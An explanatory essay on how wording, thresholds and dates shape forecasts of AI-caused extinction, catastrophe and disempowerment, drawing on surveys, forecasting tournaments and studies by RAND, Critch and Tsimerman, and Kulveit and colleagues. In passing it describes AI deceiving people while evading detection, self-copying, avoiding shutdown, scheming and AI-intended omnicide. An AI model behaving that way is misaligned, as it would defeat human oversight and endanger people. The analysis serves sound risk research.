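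But chance is a poor explanation for the difference in means. If the wording had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap of at least 3.2 points in fewer than one survey in a hundred, judging by the spread of answers in the preprint. AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2022, when 149 people answered the general version and 162 the loss-of-control version. The medians were again 5 and 10 per cent, and the means were 15.7 and 20.5 per cent.

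The wording probably affected the answers, in at least two possible ways. One is that naming a cause can make an outcome easier to imagine. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood in California caused by an earthquake than to a deadly flood somewhere in North America. Similarly, researchers who read only about "AI advances" may not have thought of losing control of AI.

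Alternatively, some respondents may have read the loss-of-control version as a conditional question, assuming that humans would be unable to control advanced AI and estimating how likely that was to end in disaster. This reading would raise their answers, just as assuming that superintelligence will arrive raises a p(doom). The survey results don't show which explanation is right. AI Impacts could test them by giving some respondents both versions and asking them to explain any difference.

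### One group, two answers

The results contain another gap, which differences between respondents can't explain. Everyone who completed the survey also received a question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, assuming someone eventually builds it. They divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. Essentially the same people each answered one of the three direct questions, and the mean across all versions was about 16.6 per cent.

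"Extremely bad" seems at least as broad as extinction or severe disempowerment, so one would expect it to receive the higher figure. Perhaps some people don't regard disempowerment as extremely bad, or expect disaster from AI below human level. Respondents also had to assign probabilities to the good outcomes, which may have lowered the figure. Wording can have far larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

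In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace defends the survey's methods and treats the similar medians as a sign that the result is robust. She argues that if one random group puts the risk at 5 per cent within 100 years, and another puts a more specific version of it at 5 per cent, then researchers as a whole must put the total risk at 5 per cent or more. This holds for people whose probabilities are consistent. But the same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control version implies that researchers must put the total risk at 10 per cent or more, while the 1,321 people asked about the total risk gave a median of 5 per cent.

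Grace is more convincing about who took part, and the figure probably doesn't come from a small group of activists. The invitation didn't mention risk, which made it less likely that worried researchers would be keener to answer, and about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 per cent.

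It is much less clear what those researchers were worried about. AI Impacts chose the broad outcome to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. Grace acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low because some respondents wrote in other risks. Someone who put extinction at 0.5 per cent and disempowerment at 4.5 would have given the same answer as someone with the figures reversed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted that the headlines of January 2024 were all about AI wiping out humanity. A separate question about extinction would have prevented that mistake. AI Impacts could have put it to a random subset of respondents and kept the old wording for the rest, to keep results comparable from year to year.

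Adding a 100-year limit to the question left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by only 1.8 points. Either respondents expected most of the danger to come within a century, or those whose question had no limit assumed one of about that length.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but was slow to publish the results. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a betting market on those results, and in March 2026 its creator extended the deadline to wait for them. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a different survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023 only about 35 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents chose slower progress. Opinion may well have shifted, but AI Impacts had asked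 a different question, which was what speed of global progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. Someone could want the leading companies to slow down and still hope for faster progress in AI for medicine.

### Tasks or occupations

Grace and colleagues found a much larger wording effect in forecasts of when machines would outperform people. They asked 1,714 respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another 774 about "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concerned feasibility rather than adoption.

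The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of automating all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. Yet an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The dates for a 10 per cent chance were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had also each produced a gap of more than sixty years between the 50 per cent dates.

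Grace and colleagues don't know why. They note that only the task question included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had also estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular surgeon's working day may make full automation seem further off. Some people may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined how long hospitals would take to replace their surgeons.

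Part of the gap may come from the statistics. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The estimate of 2116 was 93 years ahead, so for these respondents it depends heavily on the shape of the curve beyond the last point they gave. The format also affected answers to the task question, where respondents given fixed dates reached a 50 per cent chance in 34 years and those given fixed probabilities reached it in 17.

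The choice between these definitions also affects the risk question. If human-level AI has only an even chance of arriving by 2116, much of the danger from it could fall outside a 100-year window that began in 2023, but much less would if the even chance comes in 2047. The 100-year limit had a small effect, which fits the earlier date better. A government that relied on the 2116 date might think it had most of a century to prepare, although the same survey could justify a plan for the next two decades.

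Neither date is a good guide to what experts think now. Grace and colleagues note that between 2023 and 2025, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from 2039 to 2031.

### What counts as AGI

Two founders of Google DeepMind made shorter forecasts in late 2026, using different definitions. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029. His definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

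Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent and gave 65 per cent as a provisional estimate, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). Legg has used the term for a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. Almost nobody could have derived general relativity in 1911, so a system could easily meet Legg's standard and fail Hassabis's test. The two forecasts are compatible, and Legg's earlier date doesn't show that he expects faster progress.

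AI Impacts' "high-level machine intelligence" differs from both standards because it also requires machines to be cheaper than people and to do physical work such as wiring a house. An AI system that made major discoveries in physics but couldn't wire a house could meet Hassabis's standard without meeting the survey's. So even if Hassabis turns out to be right about 2029, the researchers who said 2047 could also be right.

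Describing concrete achievements helps, but a forecast that lists several is hard to judge if only some of them happen. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a panel of experts who regularly make forecasts about AI, reports that the average expert gave "rapid" progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance. In that scenario AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Anyone judging the forecast in 2030 would need a rule for what to do if AI had achieved only three of the four. A commenter on the announcement also argued that it misreports the experts' answers, which is a reason for some caution about the 23 per cent figure.

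### Familiarity and concern

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' disagreements. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 responded, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. They rated how well they knew eight technical concepts, then rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading a randomly chosen article. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

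Many respondents knew little about AI safety. In Field's results, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The abstract's figure, that only 21 per cent had heard of the idea, doesn't fit the detailed results. Thirty-three per cent had little or no familiarity with the AI alignment problem in general.

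The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with these ideas. Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could always switch off a misbehaving system. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent knew more of the safety literature and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

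Field suggests that better explanations of the basic concepts would help, but the survey doesn't show that learning them makes people worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the survey. They were far more concerned than everyone else and knew the safety concepts better, so they would strengthen the correlation even if it were weak among the rest. The pattern was milder in AI Impacts' much larger survey, where people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of risk than other respondents.

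Some of the disagreement may also be about words. Before reading the article, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both. A person can, without contradiction, think that the danger of extinction is exaggerated and worry about an AI-assisted pandemic. Neither statement defined "catastrophic", so a sceptic and a worried researcher could have been thinking of different events. Field defined AGI carefully, and an equally careful definition of "catastrophic" would have made the answers easier to interpret.

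### Asking 241 language models

Other researchers have reused AI Impacts' general question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard answered a slightly reworded version. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, so the wording is probably not the main reason the figure was so high.

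For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the question word for word to 241 AI models from 33 developers in November 2026. Each model gave a probability, a 90 per cent confidence range, a short explanation and the most likely cause from a list of four. Kauk ran every model five times at each reasoning setting it offered.

The models' median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8. The middle 90 per cent of human researchers answered between 0 and 70. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 4.6 points for the models and 23 for the researchers. Kauk averaged five answers from each model but had only one from each person, which makes the models look a little more alike than they are. Based on Kauk's reliability figures, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation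 of about 6 points, still far below the researchers' 23.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate was 7 per cent at the lowest prices and 13.2 per cent at the highest. Estimates from newer models were closer together but no higher. Across all models, loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88 per cent of answers.

The models' answers of about 10 per cent are weaker evidence about the risk than the same answers from 241 people who had studied the problem independently. The models learn from much of the same text, and developers train them in similar ways to give acceptable answers. Kauk found that 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and thinks the models probably repeat an average of what people have written. A reader who treated the 10 per cent as confirmation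 of AI Impacts' results might be counting the same evidence twice.

Below the question, Kauk's prompt also listed the four possible causes, with examples, which the researchers hadn't been shown. One of the causes was loss of control. The models' median answer was 10 per cent, the same as people's when AI Impacts' question mentioned loss of control. When it didn't, people's median was 5 per cent. The match could easily be a coincidence, but the models and the researchers weren't answering quite the same question.

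Agreement on a number also doesn't show agreement about what will happen. One model's 10 per cent might refer almost entirely to extinction this century, and another's to a gradual loss of human influence over the next thousand years. The prompt set no time window and didn't separate these outcomes. The choice among four causes shows only how the disaster would start.

The study is better evidence of what the public hears from AI systems. Someone who puts this question to several chatbots will probably get a similar figure from each and conclude that the matter is roughly settled, even though researchers' answers range from 0 to 100 per cent. Kauk warns that the models' answers may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

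Kauk suggests repeating the study with different wording. Models are well suited to this because they can answer each version in a fresh conversation, without remembering the others. A researcher could give every model AI Impacts' three versions, then ask for separate probabilities of extinction and of permanent disempowerment by 2050 and by 2100. If models that had all answered 10 per cent gave very different figures for extinction, the original question would have failed to reveal their disagreement.

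## Forecasting tournaments with fixed thresholds and dates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which every question about extinction or catastrophe specified a number of deaths or survivors and a deadline. AI experts still put the chance of extinction about eight times as high as skilled general forecasters did, and months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates.

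### Five thousand survivors

The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. Eighty were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics and mostly less than two years ahead. The other 89 were experts, about 30 of them in AI. Participants worked in teams, refined their forecasts over four stages and wrote down their reasons. The institute offered money for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

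According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, "extinction" meant that AI had killed everyone or reduced the world's population below 5,000. "Catastrophe" meant that AI had caused the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. Participants gave a probability for each outcome by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Neither definition requires anyone to estimate the value of humanity's future, so no one has to choose α.

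The threshold for catastrophe is very high, since 10 per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which sets out the thinking behind such tournaments, begins with an imaginary war between great powers that kills 600 million people, roughly ten times the death toll of the Second World War. That war wouldn't have counted as a catastrophe in the tournament.

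The median forecasts were:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The forecasts depend heavily on the threshold and even more on the date. The experts thought catastrophe by 2100 was four times as likely as extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters thought it was nearly six times as likely. The experts also thought extinction by 2100 was 150 times as likely as extinction by 2030, and the superforecasters thought it was 3,800 times as likely. If the tournament had asked only about "existential risk from AI", nobody could have told how much of the gap between the groups came from people imagining different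 disasters or different deadlines.

But the two groups were answering the same questions, so most of the gap must have another source. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's mind much, although participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

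Some of the difference may come from who took part. Readers of the results pointed out that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 3 per cent figure is therefore the median forecast of about 30 people who were willing to spend months on the question, and it may not represent the views of AI researchers in general.

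Precise definitions also didn't guarantee careful answers. One participant recalled people who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. In a related survey, members of the public put the risk at about 5 per cent when asked for a percentage, and at about 1 in 15 million when asked for odds and given different examples. A member of the institute's staff thought the format would have affected experts and superforecasters less, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the tournament didn't test it.

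### Why nobody can collect on extinction

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accurate forecasts, but this can't work for human extinction. The organisers could score forecasts and pay prizes only if people survived, and in that case the best answer would always have been 0 per cent. A participant who cared only about the money would therefore answer 0 per cent, whatever they believed.

The forecasts also can't be scored until 2100, and if humanity survived, the participants' scores would differ little. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so penalties range from 0 to 1. If humanity survived, a forecaster who had put the risk at 3 per cent would get a penalty of 0.0009, and one who had put it at 0.38 per cent would get about 0.00001.

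Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed a way round this called reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. In their basic version, researchers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The researchers can check these predictions within days.

Suppose your team has to predict what another careful team will say about extinction by 2100. If you expect them to study the evidence and report their honest estimate, your best strategy is to do the same, because two teams that reason well from the same evidence should reach similar answers. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because neither team can do better by changing its strategy alone. But there are other equilibria. The teams could secretly agree to say 50 per cent, or both could guess an obvious round number without doing any work.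 The organisers have to prevent this, and each team has to believe that the other is trying to find the truth.

The tournament used a version of reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. Participants gave their own probabilities, which are the ones in the table, and then predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. As Hadshar describes it, only the predictions about other people affected the reciprocal score, so participants had no direct financial reason to get their own probabilities right.

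Reciprocal scoring also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that agreement between teams doesn't guarantee that they are right. If both groups in 2022 had overlooked the same danger, they could have predicted each other's forecasts perfectly and all been wrong.

People with high reciprocal scores tended to think the risk was lower. The top fifth of AI experts by this score gave a median extinction risk of 0.24 per cent by 2100, compared with 3 per cent for AI experts as a whole. But that top fifth was only five people, and the score may partly measure how well someone knows the other participants, so the result doesn't show that the best forecasters weren't worried. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts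 with one another. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts.

Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. The worried group would have scored badly for that reason even if they were right about AI.

### What had happened by 2025

The tournament also had short-run questions, partly to find out whether the people who were right about the near future agreed about the distant future. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

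| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting it to improve faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules,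 one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction or catastrophe, so we can't use the 2025 results to choose between 0.38 per cent and 3 per cent.

They do give some reason to doubt the superforecasters' judgement about AI in particular. The overall accuracy scores also cover subjects such as nuclear weapons and carbon capture, and someone could do well on those while badly misjudging AI. But assuming faster progress probably wouldn't have closed the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1 per cent, up from 0.225 per cent for AI extinction without that assumption, while the experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent.

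More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent. Naming a judge avoids the argument over what counts as AGI, and anyone could check the result, but participants had to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology.

### Twenty-two people and a million years

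Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction. The institute had already run a smaller project that examined those arguments at much greater length. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

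In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. The collapse had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years.

The definition has exact numbers, but nobody could confirm that a collapse met it until about a million years after the collapse began. Although the clairvoyant from the clarity test could answer the question at once, a historian in the year 3000 could say only that the economy hadn't recovered yet. Participants therefore had to judge whether a collapse would be permanent, much as they would have under Ord's definition.

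At the start, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.10 per cent and the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the public and political response to AI, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Participants on each side could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

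Rosenberg and colleagues then changed the question:

| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any of a wider set of bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The wider set included extinction, a fall of half in the world's population, and average human wellbeing below 4 on a scale of 10.

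The outcome in the second row can occur even if billions of people survive. The ratio between the forecasts falls from about 170 to 32 there, but the gap in percentage points grows from about 20 to 31. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer together, which is true only of the ratio. The sceptics' doubts about whether AI could kill everyone explain only part of the disagreement.

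In the third row the gap is only 10 points, and the concerned group's figure is a third higher than the sceptics'. Because the outcome and the window both changed, the study can't show exactly how much each contributed to the difference. A rough calculation suggests both mattered a lot. If the sceptics' 30 per cent came from a constant annual hazard over 1,000 years, the risk of one of these outcomes by 2100 would be about 2.7 per cent. The shorter window would account for the drop from 30 to 2.7 per cent, and the narrower outcome for the drop from 2.7 to 0.12 per cent.

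The sceptics probably didn't assume a constant hazard, because they expected the danger to come late. The median sceptic thought AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant said 2045. One sceptic wrote that their view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The sceptics therefore probably put the risk before 2100 below 2.7 per cent, which would make the time window more important than the calculation suggests.

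Superforecasters had shown the same pattern after the tournament. Assuming that AGI arrived by 2070, moving the deadline for extinction from 2100 to 2200 tripled their median, from 1 to 3 per cent. The AI experts' median rose only from 6 to 7. (These questions covered extinction from any cause and didn't define it.)

The two sides' different timelines are still a real disagreement, because a government planning for the next 20 years would want very different policies if AI were likely to take over by 2045 than if a takeover were likely only by 2450. Both groups thought powerful AI would probably be built this century. Sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about how soon after that AI would far surpass people, how likely it was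 to develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

Better questions about the near future didn't resolve this either. The most promising one was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with one sceptic and one concerned participant whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. A positive finding would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant's estimate would rise much more than the sceptic's. A negative finding would narrow it to about 19. The expected gap, weighted by how likely the pair thought each result was, was about 21.5 points, only 5 per cent smaller.

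### Disempowerment without deaths

The tournament's name refers to existential risk, but its questions left out every future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Hadshar's account of the arguments suggests that this affected what participants discussed. Several teams spent time on how AI could reach the last few thousand people. One noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and another that AI would have no more reason to exterminate remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. These are good reasons to give a low probability to fewer than 5,000 survivors, but they have almost no bearing on whether survivors would have any control over their future.

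Rosenberg and colleagues' definition has the same gap. The researchers wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition, but couldn't find a satisfactory way to judge whether a permanent dystopia had arrived or humanity's potential had been destroyed. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe because they had come to think an AI "takeover" was more likely instead. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition includes permanent disempowerment, so under it that change of view might not have lowered the estimate.

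Forecasts of when AI would displace humans suggest how much the definition could matter. The question asked when AI's power over people would match or exceed the power people had over other species in 2023. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, yet the group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was only 20 per cent. Some participants must therefore have expected AI to dominate the world while humanity survived. Anyone who regards that as disempowerment would need a figure much higher than 20 per cent, although Rosenberg and colleagues point out that not all participants would have thought the outcome bad. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

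In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters about several kinds of harm, some much smaller than extinction, and it published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. The superforecasters were more worried than the experts at this threshold, the reverse of the 2022 result for extinction, so calling them "sceptics about AI risk" would be misleading without saying which risk.

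The panel also forecast the earlier catastrophe outcome, the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The experts' median probability of this happening by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. These medians differ by nearly as much as those of superforecasters and AI experts did in 2022, so a forecast for 2100 is hard to interpret unless it comes with an assumption about AI progress over the next few years.

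Even with a fixed death threshold, the panel disagreed about AI's causal role. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others treated dangers such as war or disease as largely separate from AI.

Exact criteria can also exclude an event that most people would think relevant. The panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. The institute was right to stick to its clear rule, but a reader who saw only the answer "no" would have a poor idea of what governments were doing.

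Losses of power are harder to count than deaths, but the panel's question about democracy suggests one way to start. It used an existing classification of countries, the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. This measure would count some AI-assisted dictatorships in which nobody died, but it would miss a country that kept its elections while its government handed the important decisions to AI, unless the index also measured how much elections still affected those decisions.

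## Two research programmes built on two endpoints

In 2025 two groups of researchers published studies of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, using methods that had almost nothing in common. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked whether AI could kill every human being. They worked out what various disasters would do and whether anyone would survive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues asked whether people could permanently lose influence over their own societies. They examined why companies and governments serve people, and whether these institutions would still do so once AI did most of the work.

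### Could AI kill everyone?

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes the RAND study, which tested the hypothesis that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". The researchers thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out, but one convincing scenario would prove them wrong. They didn't estimate a probability, because they doubted that forecasts of extinction were much use to policymakers. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

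This sets a very high severity threshold. Vermeer points out that a disease killing 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

The team considered nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the planet. It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it used all of them. The team couldn't rule out extinction from an engineered pandemic, but couldn't tell whether it was likely. Ordinary climate change wouldn't make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but the team concluded that someone could in principle do so deliberately. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's report, which calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" but adds that it is unclear how AI might be instrumental.

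Whether the hypothesis was refuted therefore depends on what it means for AI to be the threat. If people could heat the planet without AI's help, a defender of the hypothesis could say that the threat comes from people. A critic could answer that an AI system able to organise the same project would be an extinction threat too. The hypothesis specifies the outcome exactly, but it doesn't specify AI's causal role or how convincing a scenario must be to count as "conclusive".

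The researchers concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of causing it, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. These are the indicators to watch, and they are much easier to observe than extinction. Testers can measure how well a model deceives people, and engineers can judge whether robots could keep a power station running by themselves. Vermeer notes that developers have already observed AI that can scheme and deceive.

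Studying three scenarios can't show that AI is unable to kill everyone, because there may be other methods. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND's researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three.

### All humans, or almost all

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a similarly narrow endpoint for a different purpose, which is to answer people who ask how AI could cause extinction. It defines an "omnicide" as an event that kills all or almost all humans, and sorts omnicides into five categories by who, if anyone, intended to kill. An omnicide can be unintentional, or it can be intended by a state, another institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or an AI system itself. These categories cover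 every possible omnicide, and the paper illustrates each one with a story.

The five categories don't cover every possible extinction. Critch and Tsimerman leave out infertility and falling birth rates, because nobody would have been killed. If people gradually stopped having children because they preferred the company of machines, humanity could die out in a way that fits none of the categories.

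Omnicide includes the killing of "almost all" humans, so a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would presumably qualify, though RAND wouldn't count it as extinction. The two groups also treat intention differently. Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that extinction in its three scenarios wasn't plausible unless somebody was trying to cause it. Critch and Tsimerman borrow a principle from the law of murder, and call an omnicide intentional if somebody meant to kill some people and almost everyone died as a result. A war that unexpectedly killed nearly everyone would therefore be intentional in their taxonomy, even if nobody was trying to cause extinction.

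In their story of an unintentional omnicide, robots take over nearly all work and gain legal rights, and humans become a minority of consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve. RAND's conclusion doesn't rule this out, because none of its scenarios involved an economy that had stopped feeding people. Until the famine, the story closely follows the process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

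### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The more important reason may be that these systems depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

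As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more kinds of work, companies that replace their staff will outcompete those that don't. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If wages disappeared, people would lose their bargaining power as workers and, unless someone redistributed the money, their influence as customers. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. It would also have less reason to fear them, because it could use AI to replace police officers and soldiers who might refuse orders.

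The government might respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the problem, because citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to win support for further automation. Eventually people would be permanently disempowered. This could happen without any AI system seeking power at any stage, even if each one did exactly what its owner asked.

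Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that destroys the people who believe in it usually dies out with them, which limits the harm it can do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have a shrinking share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. It isn't clear how far relative disempowerment would have to go to count as an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues call the economic version an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards don't fall, but describe the cultural version as "not obviously bad in and of itself". They leave it to other researchers to find the point beyond which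 human influence is critically compromised. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even if researchers consider only military systems.

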